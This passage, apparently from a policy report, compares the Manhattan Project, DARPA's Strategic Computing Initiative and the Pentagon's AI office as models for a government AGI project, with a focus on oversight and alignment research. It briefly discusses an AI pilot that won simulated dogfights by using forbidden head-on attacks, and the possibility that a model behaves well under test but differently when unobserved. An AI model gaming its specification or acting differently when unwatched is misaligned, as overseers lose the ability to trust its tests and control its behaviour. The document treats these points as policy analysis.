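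### What Groves controlled

Groves, who soon became a general, answered to a committee with one representative each from the Army, the Navy and Bush's office. A few senior officials, including the secretary of war and the Army chief of staff, kept control of broad policy. The War Department hid most of the project's money in larger appropriations and told only a handful of congressional leaders what it was for.

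His most unusual power was over materials. A federal War Production Board rationed scarce goods through priority ratings, the wartime counterpart of the DX rating that the US-China commission wants for AI suppliers. Officials kept the project's general rating in line with other war construction to avoid attracting attention, according to the District's own history (Manhattan District, 1947). But from September 26, 1942, the District could itself assign AAA, the top rating, to orders that needed it. In June 1943 the board let it rate its purchases of machine tools and capital equipment without the usual investigation and approval. The District often misjudged how much steel, copper and aluminum it would need but received allotments anyway, and it used silver where copper was short. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a scientific adviser to the project, told an interviewer that the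 AAA rating was one of the project's turning points (Nuclear Museum, 1965).

Few of the ordinary procurement rules applied to Groves. A law passed in December 1941 let the President exempt military buyers from most government contracting rules, so the Army could choose a company and negotiate without competitive bids. The chemical company Du Pont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The Army took over farmland in Washington State and Tennessee and gave some families only weeks to leave. The goal was a working bomb in time for use in the war, and Gosling writes that Groves made all his decisions accordingly. The project had no detailed requirement like the Navy's for Tidewatch.

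The project used concurrency, the overlap of development and production, on a huge scale. One uranium plant took about a quarter of the budget, and the Army began building it before anyone had made a satisfactory version of the porous barrier on which the process depended. The designers of the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima never gave it a full test, because they trusted its simple mechanism and had very little uranium to spare.

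This haste led the project to abandon at least one good idea. In November 1942 its leaders dropped the centrifuge, a spinning machine for separating uranium, because Westinghouse's model kept breaking. After the war, small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union made centrifuges work with fairly minor changes, and Ord estimates they were about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. He thinks the wartime engineers had committed too early to a poor basic design. A manager of alignment research with a fixed deadline could easily make the same mistake and drop a method that had failed in its first form but needed a fresh start.

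Ord puts the total cost at $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 dollars. That equaled only nine days of American war spending, or about 0.75 percent of one year's national output. Spending peaked at 0.4 percent of output in 1944, so Chessen and Martell's figure of 0.4 percent a year describes the peak rather than a typical year. The two production sites, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford, took 80 percent of the money. Another 8 percent went to research and development, including the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, which designed the bombs. The contractors employed about 125,000 people in June 1944, and perhaps 500,000 worked on the project at some point, since bad conditions drove many to leave. Between 6,000 and 10,000 were scientists.

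The scientists mostly remained civilians. The *Groves-Conant Letter* (1943), which set up Los Alamos, laid out a plan for the laboratory's scientific staff to become commissioned officers once the dangerous work began. Several physicists objected to working in uniform, and the Army never carried out the plan. The University of California ran the laboratory under contract. A military owner can evidently leave its researchers in civilian jobs when it needs them badly enough.

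### Could a bomb set the air on fire?

The project's most famous safety question came up in the summer of 1942, when a group of theorists under Robert Oppenheimer, later the director of Los Alamos, met to discuss bomb design. Edward Teller pointed out that a bomb would make the air around it far hotter than anything seen before on Earth. He worried that nitrogen nuclei in the air might then fuse and release enough energy to set off the nitrogen next to them, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Oppenheimer took this concern to his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run such a risk.

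The reaction would die out if, at every temperature a bomb could produce, the air lost energy through radiation faster than it gained energy from fusion. Electrons in the hot air radiate energy, and most of that radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. Hans Bethe and others in the group reworked the numbers and concluded that the reaction would die out. Teller agreed. Ord explains that the danger had appeared only because Teller's assumptions were very conservative.

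According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, physicists knew by the first test, on July 16, 1945, that a bomb could not ignite the atmosphere, and Enrico Fermi was jokingly taking bets on whether it would. Groves, Oppenheimer, the secretary of war, or the President could have called off the test. But they all depended on the same small group of physicists, and no outside body had the knowledge or the authority to overrule them.

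Ord credits the scientists with taking the question seriously but criticizes how they settled it. Because of wartime secrecy, nobody outside the project reviewed the calculation, and the people doing it wanted their country to have the bomb. He suggests that a second team could have worked on the problem separately and a "red team" could have made the strongest case for stopping. He also points to a later error. In 1954, Los Alamos scientists predicted that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield five megatons, but it yielded about three times as much because they had wrongly treated one form of lithium as inert. By then a civilian agency owned the laboratory, so the weakness Ord describes probably has more to do with secrecy than with military command.

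The accidents at Los Alamos are also hard to blame on generals. To study how close a ball of plutonium was to a chain reaction, physicists there surrounded it by hand with material that reflected neutrons back into it. On August 21, 1945, six days after Japan announced its surrender, Harry Daghlian was working alone at night, against the rules, when he dropped a heavy brick onto the assembly. He died of radiation sickness 25 days later. The laboratory tightened its rules but let people keep working by hand. In May 1946, in front of seven other people, Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold two metal shells apart around the same ball of plutonium. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. The laboratory moved such experiments to remote control only after this second accident.

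The Army still owned Los Alamos on both dates and could have insisted on remote control after the first death. But the war was over, and the dangerous habits were the scientists' own. Experts who work with a hazard every day can become careless about it no matter who owns the laboratory, which is a reason to have outside inspectors.

### After the German threat

Many of the scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb. In a comment on Wellerstein's *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (2012), Norris writes that Groves was convinced by about the beginning of December 1944 that Germany did not have one, and that he tried to limit who heard this so that the scientists would keep working. The following April, with Germany collapsing, Groves gave the secretary of war a different justification. He wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945)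 that the bomb should help win "the present war more quickly" and that a continued American lead in atomic weapons would make the country safer afterward.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, left that December. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. When Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he asked to go home. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a file accusing him of spying. The accusations were quickly discredited, but the chief still forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

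Rotblat's colleagues most often said they stayed to see whether the theory worked. Some stayed because they thought the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some because they feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

Rotblat's departure may have been less simple than he made it sound. Wellerstein reports that the biographer Andrew Brown believes the British partly pushed him out. Groves was quarreling with the British about foreign scientists, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. Rotblat published his account only in 1985, and he admitted that he had left out personal matters. Even if Brown is right, it is troubling that security officers made Rotblat keep silent, because colleagues who shared his doubts could not learn that he had acted on them.

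The Franck Report of June 1945 was a more organized attempt to change the project's course. James Franck, a refugee from Germany with a Nobel Prize in physics, chaired a committee of seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory. They predicted that the United States could not keep its monopoly for long, and that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and ruin the chance of an international agreement. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island. Franck took the report to Washington, but it had no visible effect. A committee advising the President had already recommended using the bomb, and a panel of four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, soon said it could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

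In July the physicist Leo Szilard, who also worked in Chicago, collected signatures for a petition asking that Japan get a chance to surrender before the United States used the bomb. He sent it through Army channels. Groves held it until August 1, and Truman apparently did not see it before the attack on Hiroshima five days later.

A civilian project might have ended the same way, since Truman and his secretary of war were civilians and most of their scientific advisers agreed with them. Army control had more effect on what the scientists could learn and whom they could reach. Most of Chicago's work was finished by 1945, which gave its scientists time to think about consequences, but the critics among them also had little leverage because finishing the bombs no longer depended on them.

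### Congress takes the program from the Army

The War Department drafted the first bill for peacetime control of atomic energy, according to the Nuclear Museum. In October 1945, Truman urged Congress to pass this May-Johnson bill quickly, and Groves, Bush and Conant testified for it. The bill called for a commission to run the program but allowed military officers to sit on it or manage its work.

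Many scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge objected. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex, they thought the bill kept nuclear research under military control, and with the war over, they wanted to exchange findings freely again. But according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and, with some misgivings, Oppenheimer thought the bill acceptable. Opposition grew in Congress too, and Truman withdrew his support.

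Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced a replacement bill on December 20. Groves complained that it had weak security provisions, gave the military too small a role, and put the weapons in civilian hands. Congress passed an amended version, which Truman signed on August 1, 1946. At the end of the year the Army handed the program to a new Atomic Energy Commission, which had five civilian members and managed both military and peaceful uses. The scientists did not get everything they wanted. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that last-minute changes added heavy punishments for spreading nuclear secrets. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had lobbied for full civilian control, told The Harvard Crimson that the bill was "terrible but not as bad as it might have been."

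The military kept a good deal of influence. A Military Liaison Committee advised the commission on defense matters and could take its objections to the President through the service secretaries. An officer had to head the commission's weapons division, and the President could order the commission to hand bombs to the armed forces. The commission and the military then fought over who should hold the weapons. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield* dates the issue to the summer of 1947 and the main struggle to 1948, when Truman decided in the commission's favor. But over the following decade, presidents moved most of the stockpile into military custody.

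### What carries over to AGI

The Army was a sensible owner in 1942 because the work ahead was mostly construction. No company had a bomb program, the physicists worked at universities, and someone had to build factories based on laboratory results. In AI, by contrast, private companies already employ the leading researchers, own the training methods and operate huge data centers. A new military entity would have to hire those people away, take over their companies or pay the companies to do what they already do. Groves relied on companies too, but Du Pont had no atomic business of its own to give up. An AI company that lent its researchers and chips to the Pentagon might neglect a product with a billion users.

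Groves's powers over supply would be easier to use again. If electricity, land or chips held an AGI project back, priority ratings and quick contracts could help a great deal. It is less certain that officials could use such powers as freely in peacetime. Groves acted during a world war, when few people knew what he was building, and Ord warns that AI may involve neither total war nor a weapon.

The Manhattan Project lends little support to Aschenbrenner's argument about theft. The Army hid the project from the public and most of Congress, yet Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave the Soviet Union a detailed account of the plutonium bomb. Groves later admitted, in a letter Wellerstein reproduces, that he had cleared some people despite considerable doubt about their loyalty because he needed their knowledge. The Pentagon would face the same trade-off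 between security and talent with foreign AI researchers, though private companies might well do worse against a determined spy service.

The project's safety record is the hardest part of its history to apply to AGI. The question of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere arose three years before there was a bomb to test, and a few theorists could answer it by calculation. Their answer was reassuring and did not delay the project. Nobody knows what Groves would have done if, in the spring of 1945, they had asked for three more months of experiments without being able to say how likely a disaster was. Alignment researchers might well have to make that sort of request, because they cannot calculate whether a model is aligned. An owner like Groves, who judged everything by the delivery date, would be under great pressure to refuse.

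Congress also did not move the program from the Army to civilian control until more than a year after the bombings, when the scientists could speak in public and the emergency had passed. In an AGI project the most dangerous decisions might come during training or in the first days after it. If Congress wanted civilians to make those decisions, it would have to give them the authority before training began.

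## DARPA and the Strategic Computing Initiative

DARPA, the first of the three possible homes for an AGI project, has tried once before to build intelligent machines. Between 1983 and 1993 it spent about $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, hoping for computers that could see, understand speech and reason. The program produced a good deal of useful technology, but not those computers. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman 2002) is a history of the program, and some of its best evidence came from papers that former employees had kept in garages and attics. DARPA commissioned the book but then withdrew its support, because a new office head thought that a favorable book would look like a whitewash and a critical one would help the agency's enemies.

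### An agency without laboratories

President Eisenhower created the agency in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Part of its first job was to restrain the military services, one of which had proposed a base on the moon. Within a few years it was promoting new technology instead.

DARPA has no laboratories of its own. It hires program managers, usually scientists or engineers who come for three to five years, and gives them unusual freedom. A manager picks a problem, persuades the agency to fund it, and chooses universities and companies to do the research. If the idea works, a military service or a company is supposed to take it over and turn it into a product. DARPA also pays for small trial projects called seedlings, meant to move an idea from "disbelief" to "mere doubt".

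This arrangement lets a small staff try many things and drop the ones that fail, which Roland and Shiman suggest is perhaps 85 percent of them. The arrangement doesn't eliminate paperwork. Roland and Shiman's own contract passed through a chain of intermediaries and took eight months to settle, and Roland concluded that DARPA stays lean by leaving the bureaucracy to other institutions.

Congress gave DARPA $4.322 billion for fiscal 2026, and the President has requested $5.039 billion for 2027. That money has to cover biology, aircraft, materials and other fields besides computing. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power alone in 2024, which is more than DARPA's entire budget today, and the leading companies have grown much larger since. To build AGI, DARPA would need many times its present budget, and its staff, who are used to supervising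 dozens of modest contracts, would have to manage a single very large one.

### The pyramid and the time line

Strategic Computing began with Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office and had helped design the technology behind the internet. He believed that chips, computer design and AI software were all ready for rapid progress, and that DARPA could advance them together. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, had to get the money. The Reagan administration was increasing military spending, and Japan had just announced a national program to build a "Fifth Generation" of computers. Cooper came to see the Japanese program as an excellent argument to use in Congress, though not as a major threat.

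Kahn drew his plan as a pyramid. The bottom layer was infrastructure, such as networks and machines for researchers. Better chips came next, then computers with many processors working at once, then AI software for vision, speech, language and expert reasoning. Each layer would make the next possible. Three military applications were near the top, and the peak was a broad capacity for machine intelligence that people could apply to almost anything.

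Cooper insisted on the applications because he doubted that Congress would pay for a "technology base" with no stated use. He also wanted dates. Kahn objected that nobody could have asked the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe in advance what they would find. The plan DARPA published in October 1983 contained both Kahn's pyramid and a set of time lines running to 1993. Roland and Shiman argue that the two were incompatible, since Kahn wanted researchers to find out what was possible and let the uses follow, while Cooper wanted engineers to commit to a use and expect the necessary discoveries to be made on schedule.

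DARPA also chose the applications with customers in mind, intending one for each of three services, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, a review of the history. Kahn had first wanted a robot submarine, but the Navy was already doing secret research in that area, so he settled for a land vehicle for the Army.

| Demonstration | Intended user | What DARPA planned | Result |
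|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Land Vehicle | Army | Drive 50 kilometers across country at up to 60 km/h, scout a target and report back | Reached 20 km/h on a road in 1987; canceled in 1988 |
| Pilot's Associate | Air Force | Listen to the pilot, watch the aircraft's systems, assess threats and revise the mission plan | Some useful components; canceled before completion |
| Naval battle management | Navy | Track forces, predict the outcome of different actions and draft plans | Two expert systems that the Navy used for planning and analysis |

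These plans far exceeded the technology of 1983. DARPA estimated that the land vehicle's vision system would need to execute 10 to 100 billion instructions per second, while existing machines could execute 30 to 40 million. The faster computer also had to fit inside the vehicle and run on less than a kilowatt.

### A vehicle built for its demonstrations

The land vehicle shows most clearly how promised demonstrations shaped the research. DARPA hired the aerospace company Martin Marietta to build it in August 1984. Most of the researchers who were supposed to invent its vision software got their contracts in 1985, and some in 1986. Martin's engineers could not wait for them, because DARPA had added an extra demonstration for May 1985, perhaps to coincide with budget hearings in Congress. The engineers bought what parts they could and built a boxy, eight-wheeled machine around them.

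The vehicle passed, following 1,016 meters of road in 1,060 seconds, somewhat slower than a person walks. The rules let it drive without using its vision system for up to a quarter of the way. Six months later it had to reach ten kilometers per hour.

Getting a computer to recognize a road turned out to be much harder than expected. Shadows, patches of new asphalt and low autumn sun reflecting off pebbles all caused the software to make mistakes. A program that worked on a straight road failed on a curve, and one that worked on hills ran too slowly. Under pressure to meet the next demonstration date, the engineers increasingly worked on the specific tasks in the demonstration instead of a general ability to see. For a time they used a program that assumed the ground was perfectly flat. One of their lessons from the first demonstration was that "too much time was wasted doing things not appropriate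 to proof of concept".

The vehicle was also supposed to be a test bed for the university researchers, but they could rarely get time on it. Martin ran more than 400 tests in the two months before one demonstration. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University eventually got money to convert a van into their own vehicle, Navlab. In early tests it moved at ten centimeters per second, which was fast enough for their purposes because they didn't have to demonstrate it to an audience.

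In November 1987 Martin's vehicle averaged 14 kilometers per hour and steered around trash cans in the road. A review panel visited the next day. One member, Takeo Kanade, praised the engineers but called the program "too much demo-driven" and said they spent much of their effort looking for existing techniques to use. Kanade worked at Carnegie Mellon and so had an interest in the rival vehicle, but the engineers' account of their priorities supports his complaint. DARPA dropped the remaining milestones and canceled the program the following April. The Army had no requirement for a robot vehicle, and one officer had pointed out that this one was huge, slow and painted white. The Army did not object to the cancellation.

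An AGI project would probably face similar pressure to prepare for demonstrations. If officials promised Congress that a model would plan a military exercise by a certain date, the staff would train and test it for that exercise. Alignment researchers, like the university teams, would need time on the same system for experiments that might contribute nothing to the demonstration, including some meant to make the model fail.

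The naval program went better, largely because the Navy wanted it. DARPA set up a test room near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii, gave it the same data as the operations staff, and kept it separate so that mistakes could do no harm. Naval officers tried each version and told the developers what was wrong. By 1987 one of the expert systems, which tracked ships' readiness, was doing in 90 minutes what had taken the staff 15 hours.

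Secrecy hindered the work even there. Carnegie Mellon was developing a related system for an aircraft carrier, the *Carl Vinson*, but its researchers did not have security clearances and did not want them. The Navy added classified information to the system and removed it before sending the system back, so the researchers had to use made-up data to improve a body of knowledge they were not allowed to see. Alignment researchers outside a classified AGI project would be in much the same position if they could not see how people were using the model or what it had done wrong.

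### Budget cuts and departing managers

Strategic Computing lost much of its money in 1986, when Congress cut military research and a new deficit law forced further reductions. The combined cuts averaged 27 percent across DARPA's research offices, but offices that worked more directly on military missions lost much less. The main computing office's funding for Strategic Computing fell from $123.5 million to $83.4 million.

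The program also faced a skeptic in James Tegnalia, DARPA's acting director and then deputy director, who cared more about weapons than computers. He held back some of the program's funds, and under his influence the director's office repeatedly took money from computing for other projects, including a $40 million effort on tanks and antitank weapons that Congress had ordered. DARPA is supposed to be the part of the Pentagon that can ignore such immediate needs, but it evidently could not do so when money was short.

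Forced to make cuts, Stephen Squires, who managed the research on computer design, reduced the construction of prototype machines by less than 4 percent and everything else in his program by 86 percent, including general-purpose software, programming tools and methods for predicting the machines' performance. His choice was understandable, since several prototypes were nearly finished and a stopped prototype is hard to restart. But it left DARPA with impressive computers that were very difficult to program. In 1993 Congress's auditors concluded that the agency had put too much emphasis on hardware while the software was still primitive. Alignment work is more like the tools and measurement methods that Squires cut than like the prototypes.

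The program lost people as quickly as it lost funding. Kahn, Cooper and Lynn Conway, the computer scientist who had written much of the 1983 plan, had all left by the end of 1985. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the program, none of which lasted. Saul Amarel, who took over DARPA's computing office, believed in the plan but spent most of his two years defending its budget. His successor, Jack Schwartz, thought that AI was not ready for a big push and that spending more would not produce the missing ideas. He cut the office's spending on AI and robotics from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million by 1989.

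Schwartz may well have been right about the AI of his day, but a succession of managers with opposite convictions is a poor way to run a ten-year project. By the early 1990s DARPA had shifted its attention to fast general-purpose computers, and Strategic Computing ended in June 1993 without a public accounting of whether it had met its goals.

### What a billion dollars left behind

Most of the program's veterans think it made a historic contribution, and they have a reasonable case. The money helped establish computers with thousands of processors, such as the Connection Machine, as something people could buy and use. It supported MOSIS, a service that let students and researchers submit chip designs electronically and get the finished chips back. Speech recognition met or exceeded the goals set in 1983. DARPA estimated that by the fall of 1988 the program had helped about 100 people earn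 doctorates in computer science.

The defenders' favorite example is DART, a program the military used to plan the movement of troops and supplies in the 1991 Gulf War. Its admirers say its help in the war justified everything DARPA spent on AI during Strategic Computing. This claim is hard to check because nobody knows how the war would have gone with slower planning. But DART does show that a modest application could be valuable even though the grand goal was out of reach.

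Roland and Shiman are more critical of the program as a whole, concluding that it failed because its parts never connected. The vision software was not ready for the vehicle, the expert systems could not combine all the abilities their designers wanted, and the new computers did not solve either problem. They think DARPA probably spent the money at least as well as most government research programs do, but as a fund for many separate projects rather than as a coordinated attempt at machine intelligence.

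*ARPA and SCI*, a later review, draws a different lesson from the history, suggesting that it was too early to achieve many of the goals. In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, Bowen notes that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no funding while DARPA was spending huge sums on AI, and he wonders what would have happened if DARPA had supported networking instead. The comparison is a little unfair, since the web ran on an internet that DARPA's earlier research had made possible. But Roland and Shiman also consider the absence of networking the program's great omission.

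The best argument for the "not ripe" view is that DARPA mostly passed over the approach that eventually led to capable AI. Strategic Computing relied on expert systems, whose rules people wrote by hand, and largely discounted neural networks, which learn from examples. Carnegie Mellon later used neural networks in a successor to Navlab that drove at up to 62 miles per hour on the highway. Better coordination would not have helped much if the central method was wrong. Advocates of an AGI project can fairly reply that today's developers already have a method that works. They can't yet say the same about alignment, where a manager could still confidently organize a large program around the wrong idea.

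### DARPA's research on trustworthy AI

DARPA has since funded a good deal of research on whether people can trust AI systems. In 2018 it promised more than $2 billion over several years for AI research of all kinds, and part of that money went to this work. Three completed programs are the closest to alignment research.

Explainable AI, which ran from 2017 to 2021, paid about a dozen teams to build systems that could give reasons for their decisions. A typical system might label a photograph and highlight the parts that had influenced the label. David Gunning, who had managed the program, and his colleagues later reported that users preferred systems with explanations, and that explanations helped most when the AI was wrong. But explanations did not always improve users' performance, and complicated ones could make a task harder. The main difficulty for alignment is that an explanation can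 satisfy a user without accurately describing what happened inside the network.

A second program, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, began in 2019 and dealt with adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to fool a model. For example, a pattern printed on the roof of a truck might make a drone's software mistake the truck for a bus. The teams produced attacks, defenses, data sets and shared software for testing them, which DARPA handed to the Pentagon's AI office in 2024. No one, including these teams, has found a defense that works against every attack.

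Assured Autonomy, announced in 2017, tried to provide evidence that vehicles with learned components would stay safe. Boeing, for example, used a neural network to keep a taxiing aircraft on the center line by watching the runway through a camera. Researchers could mathematically prove certain facts about small networks, but for larger ones they relied more on monitors, which check whether the camera is showing something unfamiliar and, if so, hand control to a simpler system. This approach works well when engineers can define safe behavior, such as staying within a few meters of a painted line. Such a check is much harder to write for a model that gives advice or does research.

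The more recent programs, including AI Forge, have similar aims. SABER, which began in 2025, is building a team to attack the military's AI systems and find their weaknesses before an enemy does. AI Quantified looks for mathematical ways to guarantee what a model can and cannot do, instead of inferring it from a handful of tests. In the Moment studies decisions with no agreed right answer, such as which casualty to treat first, and tries to match an algorithm's choices to those of trusted people.

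DARPA also continues to make military AI more capable. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying a modified Air Force F-16, with a person supervising. The flights are meant to speed up the development of combat AI across the armed forces.

Judging by their stated aims, none of these programs is mainly about a model that pursues goals its makers did not intend. In the robustness research, the assumed danger is an outside attacker. Assured Autonomy addresses unintentional errors in unfamiliar conditions. In the Moment comes closer because it evaluates whether a system's choices reflect human values, but a model could make the expected choices in every test and behave differently when unobserved. AI Quantified might eventually help with that problem if its guarantees covered behavior outside the test.

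DARPA has seen a mild form of the problem in its own work. In a simulated dogfighting contest it held in 2020, an AI pilot beat an experienced human pilot five times out of five. The AI relied heavily on head-on gun attacks, which Air Force rules forbid in training because of the risk of collision. It had learned to win the simulated fight, but the people who set it up had not fully specified how they wanted a pilot to fly.

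### Where DARPA would fit

DARPA would be a poor home for the whole project. Congress could fix the difference in scale with money, but the agency's purpose would be harder to change. DARPA shows that something can be done and then hands it to somebody else, whereas the owner of an AGI would have to guard the model, decide who could use it, and watch how it behaved for years. During that time, the people who understood the early warning signs might leave the agency, as Kahn and Conway did.

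The best counterargument is that DARPA is good at stopping projects. Its managers often end them, and they have no fleet of ships or program of record to protect. That could matter a great deal for an owner who must be able to halt a training run. But DARPA normally stops projects because they are failing. The official in charge of an AGI project might have to stop one that was succeeding, on the advice of a few worried researchers, and the agency's history contains little evidence of how it would handle that.

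Funding alignment research would suit DARPA much better. Nobody knows which methods will work, so it makes sense to fund many and expect most to fail. DARPA could also support rival teams at universities and companies, which would provide some of the independent criticism that the Manhattan Project's physicists lacked. Those teams would need access to the project's most capable models and enough computing power to study them. Some would also need clearances, because without them they would have to work with made-up data, as the Carnegie Mellon researchers did when they needed naval data.

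DARPA could not do all of the alignment work, however. Each new model may misbehave in new ways, so the project would need its own permanent team, with people who stay longer than a program manager does and can get a training run stopped. The project's managers would also have to be willing to use the methods that outside researchers developed. The Navy used its planning software because its officers had asked for improvements and could see the hours they saved. An AGI project's managers might be less eager to adopt a test whose main effect was to delay their next model, and DARPA has no power to make them use it.

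## The Chief Digital and AI Office

The Chief Digital and AI Office, now officially the Super Intelligence Office, mostly takes AI that companies have already built and tries to get troops and Pentagon staff to use it. DARPA, by contrast, develops new technology and leaves others to put it to use. About a million people have used the office's chatbot site, and commanders have used the targeting software it now manages in a war. But the office has had four permanent chiefs since 2022, and there is no public sign that it has ever trained a large AI model.

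### Project Maven and the Joint AI Center

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to apply AI to this kind of work, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who directed the project, later said analysts had been spending 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. Maven belonged to the Under Secretary for Intelligence and Security.

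Google was an early partner in Maven but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested against military work. Maven survived because Palantir, a data company, could take over the work, and Palantir has been the main contractor ever since. An AGI project run by a single contractor might not recover so easily, since a similar protest could leave it without anyone who understood the model.

The Pentagon set up a second organization, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, in June 2018. It reported to the Chief Information Officer, who looks after the department's networks, and coordinated AI projects costing more than $15 million a year. Its early assignments included predicting when equipment would need maintenance and helping with disaster relief. The center's legal basis was section 238 of the 2019 defense policy act. Its job, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, was to "develop,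 mature, and transition artificial intelligence technologies into operational use". Its first director was Jack Shanahan, an Air Force general who had led Maven.

### One office under the deputy secretary

In December 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of the Chief Digital and AI Office to succeed the center. It absorbed the Defense Digital Service, a team of software specialists, along with the Chief Data Officer's staff and Advana, a data platform from the comptroller's office. Hicks had the new chief report directly to her because she wanted the office to be "empowered" and its work to have higher priority.

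Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it’s ‘demoting AI’* (2025) points out that the office got powers over policy, research and procurement, which the Pentagon normally divides among three under secretaries. An AGI project could benefit because one official could write the rules, pay for the research and sign the contracts. But the official who most wanted the model would also help decide what counted as safe enough.

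The merger left some awkward arrangements. By law, the Chief Data Officer still had to report through the Chief Information Officer. The Pentagon also split Maven in 2022. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, took over the imagery work, including the production of computer-vision models. The AI office managed the text functions and paid for the licenses to Palantir's software.

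### Departures and a new boss

Craig Martell, a technology executive, led the office until early 2024. Radha Plumb, an expert on defense acquisition, succeeded him that April and left in January 2025. Douglas Matty, a retired Army officer, took over in April 2025, when many of the senior staff were leaving. DefenseScoop's *CDAO's future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* quotes one official as saying, "The organization is clearly in crisis." Those who had left included the director of the Defense Digital Service and her team, as well as senior officials for analytics, acquisition, and command and control. Some left because of the Trump administration's workforce cuts and others by choice. DefenseScoop reported that the founding deputy, who had run the office several times between chiefs, also planned to leave.

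A defense official said that many of the personnel changes were improvements. But at least one important project suffered. The effort to modernize Advana lost two of its top architects and their supporting staff, who together made up nearly 60 percent of its workers, according to Defense One (2025).

The office also abolished its chief technology officer's directorate, which had received more than $340 million in fiscal 2024. An official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of ‘efficiencies’* said this would hardly matter because each of the other directorates had its own technical staff. That may be true for an office that installs software, but the owner of an AGI project would need a strong central technical group, because someone in the government has to judge whether a contractor's warnings and reassurances are right.

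On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the Chief Digital and AI Office, which had reported to him, under Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Feinberg wrote in a memo that the move would put AI strategy, development and use under one official, connect research more closely to deployment, and settle who would manage the big software platforms in the long term. He gave Michael 60 days to write an AI strategy, three months to recommend changes to the office's charter, and 120 days to propose what should happen to Advana and the Maven software.

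Shanahan, by then retired, said the message to the armed forces was that AI "isn't a priority". He also noted that the memo did not mention the office's ties to the combatant commands, which had helped test its software. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon policy official, called the demotion risky but said it could work if the services were already adopting AI on their own. A defense official replied that the change would add no layers of review. Mike Brown, a former head of the Defense Innovation Unit, which Michael now also oversees, was more favorable when the department extended the reorganization in January 2026. He said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms* that the organizations under Michael had lacked a clear focus and that grouping them looked rational.

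The critics were worried that AI would spread too slowly, but the extra step in the chain of command also matters for alignment. If the office's researchers wanted to halt a training run over Michael's objection, their chief would have to go around Michael to reach the deputy secretary. Congress could shorten the chain. In the 2024 defense act, it ordered the director of the Defense Innovation Unit to report directly to the Secretary, after officials reportedly complained that reporting to Research and Engineering had reduced the unit's influence. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress might consider the same arrangement for the AI office.

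Matty left in December 2025, after about eight months, to work on the Golden Dome missile defense program. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon AI chief departing to work on Golden Dome effort* (2025) quotes Michael as saying that the office had once had some great engineers, but that many left because the work "wasn't moving to capability". He found it hard to replace them when private companies paid so well. He set aside time every week to call and interview candidates, which he called "recruiting Tuesdays", according to Vincent's *An early look at the Pentagon’s plan to deliver AI at scale* (2025). In January 2026 the Secretary named Cameron Stanley as the next chief. Stanley came from Amazon Web Services and had earlier been chief data officer for the Pentagon's intelligence under secretary, according to CDAO's *Leadership*.

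Michael Groen, who ran the Joint AI Center after Shanahan, seems to have tired of the reorganizations. He told Breaking Defense in January that he looked forward to "the day we stop writing org charts and start writing code".

### GenAI.mil and the Maven Smart System

The office's best-known product is GenAI.mil, which went live in December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini. More than three million people are eligible to use it. CDAO's *Organization* reports that the site reached a million users in 2026 and that they had entered nearly 40 million prompts. That averages only about 40 prompts each, so many users were probably trying it out.

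New models have arrived more slowly than the department's leaders promised. According to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Secretary Pete Hegseth said in January that Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, would join the site that month. Grok did not arrive until August 31, along with OpenAI's ChatGPT (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The military version of ChatGPT is for unclassified paperwork, such as planning documents and travel forms. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic kept Claude off the site.

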